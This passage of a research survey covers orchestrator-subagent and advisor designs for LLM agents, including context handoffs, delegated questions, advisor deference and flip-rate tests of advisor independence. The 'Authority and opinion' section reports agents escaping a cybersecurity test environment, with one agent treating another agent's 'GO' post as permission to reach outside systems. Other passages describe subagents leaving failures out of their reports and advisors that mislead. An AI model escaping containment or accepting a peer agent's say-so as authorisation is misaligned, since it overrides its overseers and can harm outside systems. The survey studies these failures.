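The curated average of 94.8% is an upper bound because the researchers knew which note was correct. An orchestrator relying on the outdated conclusion would keep the outdated note and discard the correct one, so its handoff would resemble the test in which the larger models did worst.

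### Subagents that know too little

In practice, the orchestrator has to curate the context its subagents receive. In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the orchestrator chooses each subagent's instructions, context, tools and model. They tested three versions on 50 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and work with files. In one, subagents received only an instruction. In another, they inherited all of the orchestrator's context. In the third, the orchestrator selected and condensed the context that seemed relevant.

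Ruan and colleagues give overall scores of 86% without context, 84% with full context and 96% with curated context, but their scores for the three difficulty levels add up to 42, 42 and 46 tasks out of 50, or 84%, 84% and 92%. On either count, subagents did about as well with no context as with full context. The advantage of curation is less certain, since a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

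According to Ruan and colleagues, subagents without context lacked important clues from earlier steps, while those with full context had to deal with irrelevant material. Some of the subagents with full context may also have deferred to the orchestrator's mistakes. Testing this would require checking whether their wrong answers matched the orchestrator's existing conclusions.

Software repair is a clearer case of more context helping. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points during 75 repair tasks and had another agent take over. The successor always received the files as the first agent had left them, either alone or with one of three things: the full log of the first agent's work, a prose summary, or notes with fixed headings.

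| Successor's model | Files only | Full log | Summary | Notes with fixed headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (27 billion parameters) | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma (31 billion) | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral (24 billion) | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

The full log gave the highest success rate with all three models and reduced the median number of steps by 57% to 59%. Without it, successors had to work out why files had changed and repeat tests that the first agent had already run.

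These results don't contradict the danger-band study, because the inherited material was very different. Hu and Ramachandran added copies of one wrong conclusion, whereas the coding logs contained commands, error messages and test results, and the successor could rerun the tests. KC and Budathoki also told successors to treat the handoff as historical evidence and check it against the files. They did not try a version without this instruction, so its effect is unknown.

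Orchestrators sometimes omit details they have when instructing subagents. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, found this in 29 of 292 builds, or 9.9%. That is a lower bound, because it doesn't count details that the orchestrator supplied only after the subagent had written the code. On regulatory compliance tasks, the builds with omitted details averaged 0.18 and the others 0.44. Some of this gap may exist because difficult tasks have more details to omit.

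Repeated summaries lose even more. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had six models play 56 small games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. The chains of eight agents lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from its memory.

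Liu then looked for the cause in the ten games where each of three models lost the most. For the two strongest, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writer could consult the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 82% of the loss for Astra and 70% for Sol. Telling the writer to record its evidence or list open questions helped little. Observations that one agent couldn't interpret were no longer in the notes by the time a later agent could have made sense of them.

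Errors also passed down the chain. When a note by one of these two models got a rule wrong, the next note repeated the error 49% to 60% of the time and corrected it 16% to 20% of the time. Each agent had played a round of its own before writing, but one round may not have been enough to expose the mistake, so agents could have repeated it for lack of information as easily as out of deference. Such errors affected only 4% to 6% of the rules in late notes.

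### False assumptions in delegated questions

A subagent can have all the information it needs and still fail because the orchestrator asked the wrong question. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) found many such cases when they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. They asked the models to look up book release years, Nobel laureates' ages, economic growth rates and product launch dates.

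In the single-agent condition, the agent could search the web directly. Under forced delegation, an orchestrator without web access had to send each item to a subagent running the same model. Under optional delegation, the orchestrator could also answer from memory. Subagents saw only the orchestrator's question, and the orchestrator saw only their final answers.

Half of the comparison used facts from before the models' training cutoffs, when their training data ended, and the other half used more recent facts.

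| Arrangement | Accuracy on facts before the cutoff | Accuracy on facts after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Model without web search | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |

On average, delegation did little harm on older facts but lowered accuracy on recent ones by 9 to 11 percentage points. Individual results varied widely. On recent growth rates, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 89% as a single agent to 35% under forced delegation, while Qwen did better under forced delegation than alone in six of eight comparisons.

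One cause was that orchestrators added details from memory to the questions they delegated. When a user asked about the 2026 novel *The Night We Met* by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 asked its subagent what year Lord Huron's song of the same name was released. The subagent correctly answered 2015. It could not have known from the question that the user wanted a book, and it had not deferred to a belief about the year.

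GPT-5 often specified whether a title was a book, a film or a song. When it did so under forced delegation, it was right 93% of the time for older books but only 6% of the time for new ones. If the model didn't recognise a title, it tended to guess something more familiar. Single agents also added wrong details to their searches, but they saw the results alongside the user's original request and could more easily notice the mistake.

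Another case combines a distorted question with something close to deference. GPT-5 asked a subagent for the release year of the most notable film called *The Calamity Club*, which is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. The novel came up three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent still assumed the title was a film and guessed 1913, and GPT-5 accepted the answer. A more independent subagent would have replied that it could find only a novel. Similarly, an advisor asked which cache setting causes the crashes needs to be able to answer that none of them does.

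Banning orchestrators from adding details would remove some useful ones. For the book *Sebring*, the orchestrator correctly named Kristen Ashley as the author, which helped the subagent find the right work. It might be safer to include the user's exact words and label anything else as a guess, though Stojanovska and colleagues did not test this.

Some information was also lost when subagents reported back. When a website blocked access to a page, single agents still got the item right about 73% of the time, compared with 54% under forced delegation. Some subagents never mentioned the failure, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. Telling subagents to report failed visits raised GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates under forced delegation from 35% to 44%, but lowered gpt-oss's from 73% to 64%. The study does not establish how much of the overall loss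 in accuracy each of these problems caused.

### Orchestrators that overrule a correct subagent

An orchestrator can also reject a subagent's independent answer when it is correct. In one case, a gpt-oss subagent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator recalled the year as 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong."

Stojanovska and colleagues found that orchestrators rarely challenged correct answers, doing so for 0.3% of those about older facts and 0.2% of those about recent ones. They much more often sent the same task out again, which wastes effort but doesn't reject the answer. This happened after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about recent ones.

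When delegation was optional, orchestrators answered 21% of items from memory. Many of those answers may have been right, but when a confident orchestrator doesn't delegate, no subagent can correct its mistakes. For example, gpt-oss answered from memory that *The Room on Rue Amélie* came out in 2021, but got the correct year, 2018, when it had to delegate.

These low rejection rates are shares of correct answers, so they can be consistent with the large share of failures that Sowietzki and colleagues traced to ignored advice. The tasks also differed. An orchestrator can copy a release year into its answer, whereas an executor given a repair plan has to change what it is doing.

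### Passing on observations without conclusions

Evidence from code and document review does not settle how much a consulting agent should pass on. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Its score combined the share of the errors it found with the share of its reports that were correct.

The reviewer scored 28.6% when it saw only the finished work, 23.8% when it also saw the original request, and 27.1% when it had the whole conversation that produced the work. Neither of the other two scores differed significantly from the first. Song also had to exclude one run because it was impossible to confirm that its records were the model's own output, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against hiding the history from the reviewer.

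Liu's games suggest that agents can pass on more information without passing on their opinions. In one condition, each new agent received the full record of earlier rounds, with every screen and action but none of the earlier agents' reasoning. On the games where the notes had lost most, these agents did about as well as an agent that had played all the rounds and remembered its own thoughts. With GPT-6 Astra they did slightly better, but the difference was barely significant.

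For the crashing web service, a similar handoff would contain the user's original request, the log entries from before each crash, and the commands the agent has run, with their results. It would leave out the agent's diagnosis, though the choice of commands could still hint at it.

If the agent has never opened the database log, the record won't include it, but an advisor with tools can open that log itself.

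## What deployed advisor tools show the advisor

The advisor in Anthropic's commercial advisor tool has no tools of its own and works only from the executor's record, so it can't open a log that the executor left unread. Other products either give the advisor a short brief or start it with no history but let it investigate. Each design removes some kinds of accommodation pressure and leaves others.

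### One call, step by step

According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the product's documentation, a consultation goes like this:

1. The executor calls the advisor with an empty request. It decides when to ask but can't add a question, because nothing it enters in the request reaches the advisor.
2. Anthropic's server gathers the executor's full transcript, including the developer's instructions, all earlier messages and tool results, and whatever the executor has written so far in its current turn.
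3. The advisor receives this transcript as quoted material, along with separate instructions that Anthropic wrote for it.
4. The advisor reasons and writes its advice, usually 400 to 700 tokens. The server discards the reasoning and passes only the advice to the executor, which continues the task.

In the case of the crashing web service, the advisor therefore reads the user's own words and the original error messages, so it has a chance to notice if the executor misread them. The executor can't write the advisor a message that combines an unchecked assumption, one selected log and a firm conclusion.

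The executor can still ask the advisor a leading question, because the advisor also sees what the executor wrote just before the call. In Anthropic's example, the executor writes "Let me consult the advisor on this," but it could as easily write "It's clearly the cache, but let me confirm."

The advisor also sees the executor's earlier reasoning. If the executor has spent two hours repairing the cache, the advisor reads all of its reasoning from that time. The executor also chooses the evidence, since the transcript contains only the files and logs it opened. An advisor that suspects the database can recommend opening the database log but can't open the log itself.

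Quoting the transcript may weaken this pressure. A false note that Brown and colleagues planted for an AI judge had about half as much effect in the record of the agent's work as in the judge's instructions. But the advisor still responds to sentences in the quoted text. Anthropic found that a line in the user's message such as "Advisor: please keep your guidance under 80 words" works much better than an instruction that describes the advisor in the third person. A developer could add a similar line asking for a diagnosis that ignores the executor's theory, though Anthropic describes the technique only as a way to shorten the advice. A remark from the executor might also steer the advisor.

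Discarding the advisor's reasoning makes deference harder to catch. The Claude judges that Brown and colleagues studied often found the right evidence but deferred to the note anyway, and someone reading the judges' findings could have noticed. An executor that doesn't see the advisor's reasoning can make this check only if the advice includes the findings behind the recommendation.

Developers may not be able to check how often the advice merely repeats the executor's plan either. When the advisor is the newest Opus model, the advice reaches the developer's program in encrypted form, and only the executor can read it. To check, a developer has to choose an advisor that returns plain text, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

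The tool also does nothing about errors that the two models share. The advisor must be a Claude model at least as capable as the executor, so both always come from the same company.

### Consulting before the approach is settled

In its suggested instructions for coding tasks, Anthropic tells the executor to look around first, then consult the advisor before it writes anything, commits to an interpretation or builds on an assumption. Anthropic's reason is that the first consultation usually helps most, while the executor's approach is still open. This is also a good time to get an independent view, because the transcript contains some evidence but not yet much argument for one theory.

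Under the same instructions, the executor should consult the advisor again when it believes it has finished. By then the transcript contains the executor's conclusion and all the work behind it. In Claude Code, Anthropic recommends the advisor for tasks that the user wants "independently checked" before Claude declares them done. The check may well catch mistakes, but the advisor has already seen the executor's conclusion when it answers.

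Anthropic has measured what happens when developers push executors to consult earlier or more often:

| Change | Executor | Effect on task success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder before the second turn | Haiku 4.5 | About +7 |
| Same reminder | Sonnet | None measurable |
| Same reminder | Opus | Slightly negative |
| Same reminder, where the first call would otherwise come at turn 7 or later | Not specified | −3 to −4 |
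| Rule to consult before the first edit, on coding tasks | Haiku | About +7.5 |
| Similar rule, on web research tasks | Haiku | About −4 |
| Similar rule, on tasks where the executor consulted too little | Opus | +7 to +10 |

The Opus rule made almost no difference on a mixture of tasks, because it also caused unnecessary consultations. Anthropic attributes the losses from early reminders to calls made before the executor has read the problem, which give the advisor too little to work with and may replace a better call later. An early call shows the advisor less of the executor's opinion, but also less evidence.

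All these figures measure whether the executor completed the task, not how independent the advice was. A stronger model can improve the results even if it often gives way to the executor. In the earlier example of an agent that is right 70% of the time, following an advisor that echoes half of the agent's answers still raises accuracy to 75%. The figures from the tool's launch have the same limitation. Anthropic reported that Haiku's score on a web research test rose from 19.7% to 41.2% with an Opus advisor. Sonnet gained 2.7 points on software repairs, but the paired version also had extra instructions and ran without extended thinking, so the advisor wasn't the only difference.

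Sowietzki and colleagues compared several ways of deciding when to consult, using one Gemini model as the executor and a stronger one as the advisor. Their system, ARIA, takes the decision away from the executor. A separate controller looks at how far the task has progressed, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether the advisor has already spoken. These signals define 24 possible situations. The controller learns from past runs in which of them a consultation is worth its price, by maximising

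G = Y − κN,

where Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, N is the number of consultations and κ is the price of each one. On 50 software repairs, averaged over three runs, the results were:

| Who or what decides when to consult | Consultations per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 0 | 18.0% |
| Fixed rule: once, at the start | 1 | 24.0% |
| Random choice | 2.53 | 28.0% |
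| The system's own orchestrator | 0.41 | 29.3% |
| Rules based on Anthropic's guidance | 2.75 | 41.3% |
| ARIA's controller | 2.78 | 48.0% |

Random consultations helped much less than well-timed ones at a similar rate. But the timing that best helps solve the task may make it harder for the advisor to stay independent. ARIA placed 53.5% of its software consultations just before the final delivery, when the advisor sees the most of the executor's reasoning. In customer-service tasks, 82% came in the middle. An orchestrator that chose for itself when to consult did so rarely and late, with 77% of its software consultations in the last third of the task, compared with 47% of ARIA's.

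### The follow-up call

When the advice contradicts something the executor has already found, Anthropic tells the executor to call again and ask, "I found X, you suggest Y, which constraint breaks the tie?" rather than switch silently. Since the request itself is empty, the executor has to write this question in its own text before the call, and a leading question would reach the advisor the same way.

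The second call adds evidence if the executor followed the advice and a step failed, because the transcript now contains a new result. If nothing has happened since the first call, X was already in the transcript when the advisor first answered. The second call then adds pressure, because the only new information is that the executor disagrees.

That disagreement is some evidence that the advice is wrong. Suppose the advisor thinks there is an 80% chance that the database is at fault, or odds of 4 to 1, and executors object to 60% of wrong advice and 30% of right advice. An objection then halves the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%, so the advisor should still blame the database. If the executor instead reported a failed test that is eight times as likely when the advice is wrong, the original odds would fall to 1 to 2, and the advisor should change its answer.

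Anthropic justifies the call by saying that the advisor may have given the evidence too little weight. This is plausible with a long transcript, where a model can overlook a decisive line. Pointing to the line then helps, even though it was already in the transcript, as long as the advisor reconsiders the line and doesn't just react to being contradicted.

The suggested wording is fairly mild. It is a question that includes a finding and leaves both answers open, whereas the bare "Are you sure?" that Yao and colleagues tested gave no reason. But their trained models were much easier to sway after they had answered than before, and a follow-up call always comes after an answer. An executor can avoid the problem by running a test that distinguishes the two theories before it calls again. For the web service, it could count the open database connections just before the next crash.

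### Briefs, memos and fresh starts

A fresh subagent in Claude Code can run that test itself because it has tools. According to Anthropic, it receives the main agent's message, the project's standing instructions, and a snapshot of the code's status, which includes recent commits (saved changes, each with a short description). A commit named "fix stale cache entries" would reveal the main agent's theory even if the message didn't. The built-in subagents for exploring code and planning receive neither the standing instructions nor the snapshot.

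A fork receives the main agent's reasoning as its own history, so it may be more inclined to continue in the same direction than an advisor that reads the same text as a quotation. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* warns that a subagent created casually can inherit the conversation it was supposed to audit.

The main agent can also resume a finished subagent, which keeps its full history. It could therefore get a diagnosis before revealing its own theory, although revealing the theory to a second, fresh subagent would be safer.

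Vellum's *Subagent*, the documentation for another company's assistant, describes how the assistant writes a brief for a more capable advisor and waits for its guidance. The advisor doesn't have to read a long history of failed attempts, but the brief reintroduces the risk of leading questions because the assistant chooses what to include and how to phrase it.

*Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more structured brief, used in Fusion-MoA, a system for in-car assistants. The executor writes a memo that states its next action, the facts it has verified and what remains unresolved. Three reviewers read the memo, the user's latest request and the last tool result. One looks for a small improvement, one for a different approach, and one for conflicts with the requirements. None of them sees the rest of the history, so an old theory reaches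 them only if it affects the memo. However, they depend on the executor to say which facts it has verified.

In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026), a small advisor reads only the task and writes its advice before the executor starts, so the executor has no view yet for the advisor to defer to. The advice is still tailored to the executor because the advisor's training data came from an analysis of that executor's past failures. For example, the advisor might warn a financial research agent that a company publishes only percentages for its product categories, so that the agent doesn't invent dollar amounts. On a benchmark of financial questions, the advice raised the executor's score from 52.9% to 56.6%. But because the advisor gives advice only at the start, it can't respond to what the executor finds later, such as the contents of a log.

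| Design | What triggers the advice | What the advisor sees of the executor's thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's advisor tool | An empty request from the executor | The full transcript, quoted |
| ARIA | A separate controller | The record of the task so far |
| Fresh subagent in Claude Code | A message from the main agent | The message, and hints in the project's files |
| Fork in Claude Code | A task from the main agent | The whole conversation |
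| Vellum's advisor | A brief from the assistant | The brief |
| Fusion-MoA's reviewers | Start of a task, regular intervals or signs of repetition | A memo with the next planned action |
| Koyluoglu's advisor | Start of a task | Nothing |

### What a reward for success teaches an advisor

Developers can also train an advisor on how well the executor does after receiving its advice. In *ADVISD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to advise two much stronger executors, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before each executor response, the advisor reads the interaction and either gives advice or stays silent.

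A simple calculation shows how this kind of reward affects the advisor's tendency to agree with the executor. Let p be the probability that the executor's own plan succeeds, s the probability that a different plan succeeds, and u the probability that the executor switches plans when the advisor recommends switching.

- Expected success if the advisor endorses the executor's plan: p
- Expected success if it recommends the other plan: (1 − u)p + us
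- Gain from disagreeing: u(s − p)

Training an advisor on outcomes rewards it for disagreeing when the alternative plan is better and penalizes it when that plan is worse. This is an advantage over training on people's approval, which can reward agreement merely for being pleasant.

The advantage shrinks if the executor often ignores its advisor. With p at 40% and s at 70%, an advisor gains 30 percentage points by disagreeing with an executor that always listens. If the executor listens one time in six, the gain is 5 points, which is hard to detect when results vary from run to run. If it never listens, agreeing and disagreeing earn the same reward, so a habit of agreeing left over from earlier training can survive.

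The gain also grows with u, so the reward favours any wording that gets advice adopted, possibly including overstated confidence. If no plan can succeed, s and p are both zero and the advisor gets no reward for saying so. An executor shouldn't take such an advisor's silence or approval as evidence that its own work is correct.

Agrawal and colleagues address a related problem. A correction to the advice may be sensible and still make no difference to what the executor does. An executor booking a flight may need the advice "look up the passenger's number first", but gain nothing from more detailed advice about searching for flights, which it already does well. Training the advisor on corrections that don't help the executor can still change its behaviour elsewhere, because the same parameters produce all its advice.

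Their method, AdviSD, has the advisor score the executor's recorded response twice, once with the advice in view and once without. Where the advisor gave advice, AdviSD learns from a correction only if the two scores differ by more than a threshold. The threshold is high enough to exclude 95% of cases in a trial in which the advice came from an unrelated task. On BFCL-v3, a test of using software tools over several turns, the results were:

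| Advisor | Accuracy with Gemini as executor | Accuracy with Claude as executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.9% |
| Untrained | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| Trained on task success only | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| Also trained on all corrections | 62.7% | 59.7% |
| Also trained on corrections where the scores differed little | 61.1% | 58.3% |
| AdviSD | 67.8% | 63.1% |

An untrained advisor was slightly worse than no advisor, so the benefit came from the training. Part of what the advisors learned was specific to their executor. They still helped when paired with a model from the other company, but less than advisors trained for that model.

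The selection method doesn't directly reward independence. Advice can make a response easier to predict by causing it or by correctly anticipating what the executor was about to do, so an advisor could pass by restating the executor's next step.

### What executors do with advice that departs from their plan

Yang and colleagues examined this question in the records of 89 command-line tasks. Fusion-MoA's reviewers rarely objected. Of 472 usable reviews, 449 were only a fixed reply meaning the reviewer had nothing to add. The plans may have been good, or the reviewers may have known too little to criticise them or gone along with the memo. Without blind answers for comparison, the records don't show which explanation is right.

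In 20 rounds, at least one reviewer gave substantive advice. The advice matched the executor's plan in eight of these rounds and proposed something different in the other 12. The executor adopted part of the advice in two of those 12 and kept its own plan in the other 10.

Executors also change their plans without being told to. AI annotators who couldn't see the reviews judged whether the executor carried out the action in its memo. The executor changed or replaced that action in 3 of the 12 rounds in which the reviewers advised something different, and in 30 of the 75 rounds in which they had no objection. It changed its plan no more often when the reviewers disagreed, although 12 rounds are too few to rule out a modest effect.

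One of the two successes involved a failed database query. A reviewer suggested printing the server's raw reply, which revealed the error, and the executor soon fixed the query. An executor may accept advice to make a quick check more easily than advice to abandon a plan, because it can run the check without first deciding who is right.

Fusion-MoA solved 78 of the 89 tasks, and its executor alone solved 62. The reviewers' objections can hardly explain most of this difference, since they affected so few decisions. Writing the memo may have helped. The researchers also reran some of Fusion-MoA's unfinished tasks with a longer time limit, which they didn't do for the executor alone.

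In the experiment by Sowietzki and colleagues, ignored advice was the main fault in 58% of failures with ARIA, 47% with rules based on Anthropic's guidance, 16% with random timing and none when the orchestrator itself chose to consult. An agent may listen better when it has asked for help, but the orchestrator also consulted only about a seventh as often as ARIA, so it had much less advice to ignore. With ARIA, executors were most likely to ignore advice that came just before delivery.

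Anthropic tries to prevent this by telling the executor to give the advice "serious weight". The executor may depart from it if a step fails in practice or a source contradicts a specific claim. But Anthropic also suggests telling the executor that "A passing self-test is not evidence the advice is wrong", because the test may not check what the advisor had in mind. This is too strong as a general rule, since working programs pass tests more often than broken ones. The instruction should make executors less likely to reject advice, whether it is good or bad.

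Agents can be too trusting. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) had six models navigate websites, choose products and select code changes while another model advised them. Good advice raised their success rate by about 20 percentage points on average, and deliberately bad advice lowered it by about 41. Yet when asked to rate the advised action first, the models generally rated good advice above bad, so they could tell the two apart to some extent but didn't act on the difference. Using the models' own ratings to decide whether to follow the advice recovered most of the loss from bad advice and kept much of the gain from good advice.

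The advisor in that study knew the correct answer and had instructions either to help or to mislead, so its advice was more extreme than an ordinary advisor's. The agents also heard the advice before choosing, whereas Fusion-MoA's executor had already written down its next action when the reviews arrived, and the system presented the reviews as optional suggestions. The executor's earlier commitment to an action may explain why it hardly followed advice, while the agents in the study followed it too readily.

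### Authority and opinion

Agents sometimes treat a message from another agent as permission. Robinson and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which internal OpenAI models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached outside systems. The agents had been using a shared software store as a message board. One reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without authorisation. After another agent posted "GO" and an invented deadline, the first agent treated the post as that authorisation and ran the code.

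According to Anthropic, a Claude Code subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it as ordinary direction for its task, but no agent can approve an action that needs the user's permission. When a subagent reports back, the system labels the report as the subagent's own words, with no authority from the user.

These rules cover who may give instructions and grant permission, but not how much weight an opinion deserves. If the main agent writes "find the setting that makes the cache crash the service", its legitimate instruction also contains its theory that a cache setting is causing the crash.

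*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, comes closer to the question of opinions. It defines "principals" as those, such as developers and users, whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Claude should be helpful to them, but that doesn't mean pleasing them. If a user asks for a repair that Claude disagrees with, it can voice its concerns but should still attempt the repair as requested.

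Askell and colleagues warn against sycophancy out of concern for the user's wellbeing, which has little bearing on a coding agent. Their standard of honesty is broader because it forbids deceiving anyone Claude interacts with. An advisor would violate that standard if it concluded in its reasoning that the database was at fault but told the executor it was the cache. It would not violate the standard if it wrongly concluded that the cache was at fault because the executor's transcript kept repeating that theory, although the executor would receive the same wrong answer.

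## Measuring independence against helpful adaptation

Without looking inside the model, a developer can test whether an advisor gives way to the agents that consult it. The test needs cases with known answers, such as crashes whose causes engineers have since established. The consulting agent must be right in some of these cases, because otherwise an advisor that ignored everyone would get a perfect score.

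### The procedure

For each case, the developer:

1. asks the advisor for a diagnosis about ten times, in separate conversations, without the agent's view;
2. adds a wrong view to the otherwise identical message and asks ten more times, then does the same with a right view;
3. repeats these steps with a piece of evidence attached, including versions in which the evidence arrives without any view;
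4. counts how often the view made right answers wrong and wrong answers right.

Suppose the database is causing the crashes. A good advisor would respond like this:

| Agent's view | Claim alone | Claim with a log |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly blames the cache | Hardly moves | Moves some way toward the cache if the log shows it filling up before every crash |
| Rightly blames the database | Hardly moves, although moving would help | Switches to the database if the log shows connections running out before every crash |

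*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures two of these four situations. "Unsupported yielding" is giving up a right answer when the user pushes back without new information, and "rational updating" is correcting a wrong answer when the user supplies relevant evidence. The other two are also worth testing. If a bare claim corrects as many wrong answers as a claim with a log, the advisor is probably responding to the claim rather than the log. Testing the advisor with misleading logs of different strengths shows whether it weighs evidence or accepts anything that looks like evidence.

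The log alone may change the diagnosis, so the developer also sends it without an opinion. The opinion's effect is the difference between the answers to the log with the opinion and the answers to the log alone.

### Pressure and random variation

One blind answer per case isn't enough, because an advisor's answers can vary by chance. Suppose the database is at fault, and an advisor blames it in 70% of its answers and the cache in 30%, whatever the agent thinks. Two of its answers to the same message will differ 42% of the time. If a researcher keeps only the cases in which the first answer was right, 30% of the second answers will be wrong, which will look like a 30% harmful flip rate even though nobody applied any pressure.

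Taking the majority of three answers, as Brown and colleagues did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The same advisor would still follow a correct majority with a wrong one 22% of the time. The developer can measure this background rate by collecting a second batch of blind answers and counting the "flips" between the two batches.

It is also possible to compare shares of answers directly. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with and without one line of pushback from the user. Adapted to blind and informed answers, their measure is

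effect = average over cases of (informed share − blind share),

where each share is the proportion of answers that name the agent's choice. If an advisor blames the cache in two of ten blind answers and five of ten informed ones, the effect for that case is 30 percentage points. The margin of error on a single case is large, with a standard error of about 20 points, but it falls to about 2 points over 100 similar cases.

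Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 replays with eleven models, on moral judgements and arithmetic. On the longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time when the user had not challenged it. The researchers also replayed conversations containing an answer that the model rarely gave. Nine of ten models abandoned that answer 33 to 77 percentage points more often when the user disagreed with it than when the user did not. They did so almost regardless of what the user said, so most of these changes returned the model to its usual answer.

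Repeated blind answers also show how sure the advisor was. In the moral judgements, the effect of a mildly worded opposing opinion was about 40 points larger where a model's own answers were divided than where they all agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect averaged 25.5 points overall but 92 points on the ten questions where its answers were most divided. Agents are most likely to consult an advisor about hard problems, so an average over mostly easy cases will understate the pressure in practice.

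*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) separates a model's baseline tendency to yield, which doesn't depend on uncertainty, from yielding that grows as the model becomes less certain. When the user claimed to be an expert, only the baseline rose in two of the models, while only the yielding tied to uncertainty rose in GPT-5.4. The two kinds of yielding may need different remedies, since better evidence might help an advisor that yields out of uncertainty more than a warning would.

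The test message should resemble the messages that the advisor will receive. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that sycophancy benchmarks usually fix the number of turns, the content of the pushback and whether the user names an answer, although these choices affect the result. Huang and Zhang found a correlation of about zero between how models ranked on giving way to an opposing opinion and how they ranked on giving way to a challenge without an alternative answer. GPT-5-mini moved 38 points when the user stated an opinion and 5 when the user only expressed doubt, while Haiku moved 13 and 22 points respectively. A developer should therefore test the first request and the follow-up call separately.

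The answer format also matters, because under pressure models tended to shift toward the word "no" in yes-or-no questions, whichever verdict "no" stood for. An open question such as "What is causing the crash?" is therefore a better test than "Is it the cache?"

### Counting flips in both directions

Most studies report only one flip rate, as Seo and colleagues note. An advisor needs two:

- Harmful flip rate = P(informed answer wrong | blind answer right)
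- Helpful flip rate = P(informed answer right | blind answer wrong)

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) applied this pair of measures to four small open models. Each model answered a question and then saw the answers of six simulated peers. Harmful flips rose from 15.6% to 62.9% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. Helpful flips rose less, from 32.7% to 51.5%, when all six were right.

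The choice of baseline exaggerates this difference. The baseline figures come from a mixed group in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already had the most support. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were wrong (95.5% harmful flips) or right (98.2% helpful flips). Yet measured against the mixed group, wrong peers appeared to have more than twice the effect of right ones (91 percentage points against 43). Asking the model again without showing it any peer answers would have given a more neutral baseline. The questions a model gets wrong are also likely to be harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge.

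### A break-even calculation

A developer can decide whether a remedy is worth using if they know two flip rates and how often each party is right. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) states the underlying rule that the gain in accuracy equals the probability of correcting a wrong answer minus the probability of overturning a right one.

Take the one-line guard instruction that Brown and colleagues tested, which cut harmful flips by 13 points and helpful flips by 18. On a yes-or-no question, a harmful flip requires a right advisor and a wrong agent, and a helpful flip requires the reverse. If R and W are the numbers of these cases, the guard improves the advisor's accuracy only if

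13R > 18W, or R/W > 18/13 ≈ 1.38.

The table shows what happens in 100 consultations with an advisor that is right 80% of the time, if its errors are independent of the agent's.

| Agent's accuracy | Right advisor, wrong agent (R) | Wrong advisor, right agent (W) | R/W | Harmful flips avoided | Helpful flips lost | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24 | 14 | 1.71 | 3.1 | 2.5 | +0.6 |
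| 80% | 16 | 16 | 1.00 | 2.1 | 2.9 | −0.8 |

The guard helps with the weaker agent but hurts with the stronger one. It breaks even when the agent is right about 74% of the time. Shared errors shift this break-even point because they remove the same number of cases from R and W. With a correlation of 0.33, the numbers for the weaker agent become 18 and 8, and their ratio rises to about 2.3.

These results measure the accuracy of the advisor's answer, which is what matters if the agent simply adopts it. An agent that investigates objections may benefit from the guard even when the table shows a loss. With the agent that is right 80% of the time, the guard adds about two objections to wrong answers and three to right ones per 100 consultations. If the agent makes these five extra checks and finds the truth each time, it corrects two more mistakes.

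The 13 and 18 points come from one judge's reaction to a note by a supposed expert, so a developer should substitute rates from their own test. Remedies often lower both rates. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found across six methods and three datasets that models became harder to mislead only by also becoming harder to correct. They resisted the crowd best when they could check the answer themselves. For the crashing service, that suggests giving the advisor a way to count database connections instead of another instruction to stand firm.

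### Scoring by outcome or by evidence

Flip rates measure an advisor by whether its final answer was right. Shapira and colleagues object that this holds the advisor responsible for information it could not have used, and they would judge it instead by the evidence available at the time.

Outcome scoring has the practical advantage that nobody has to decide how strong the evidence was. It also measures whether the service gets repaired, which the agent's owner cares about. But its results depend on which cases the researcher chooses.

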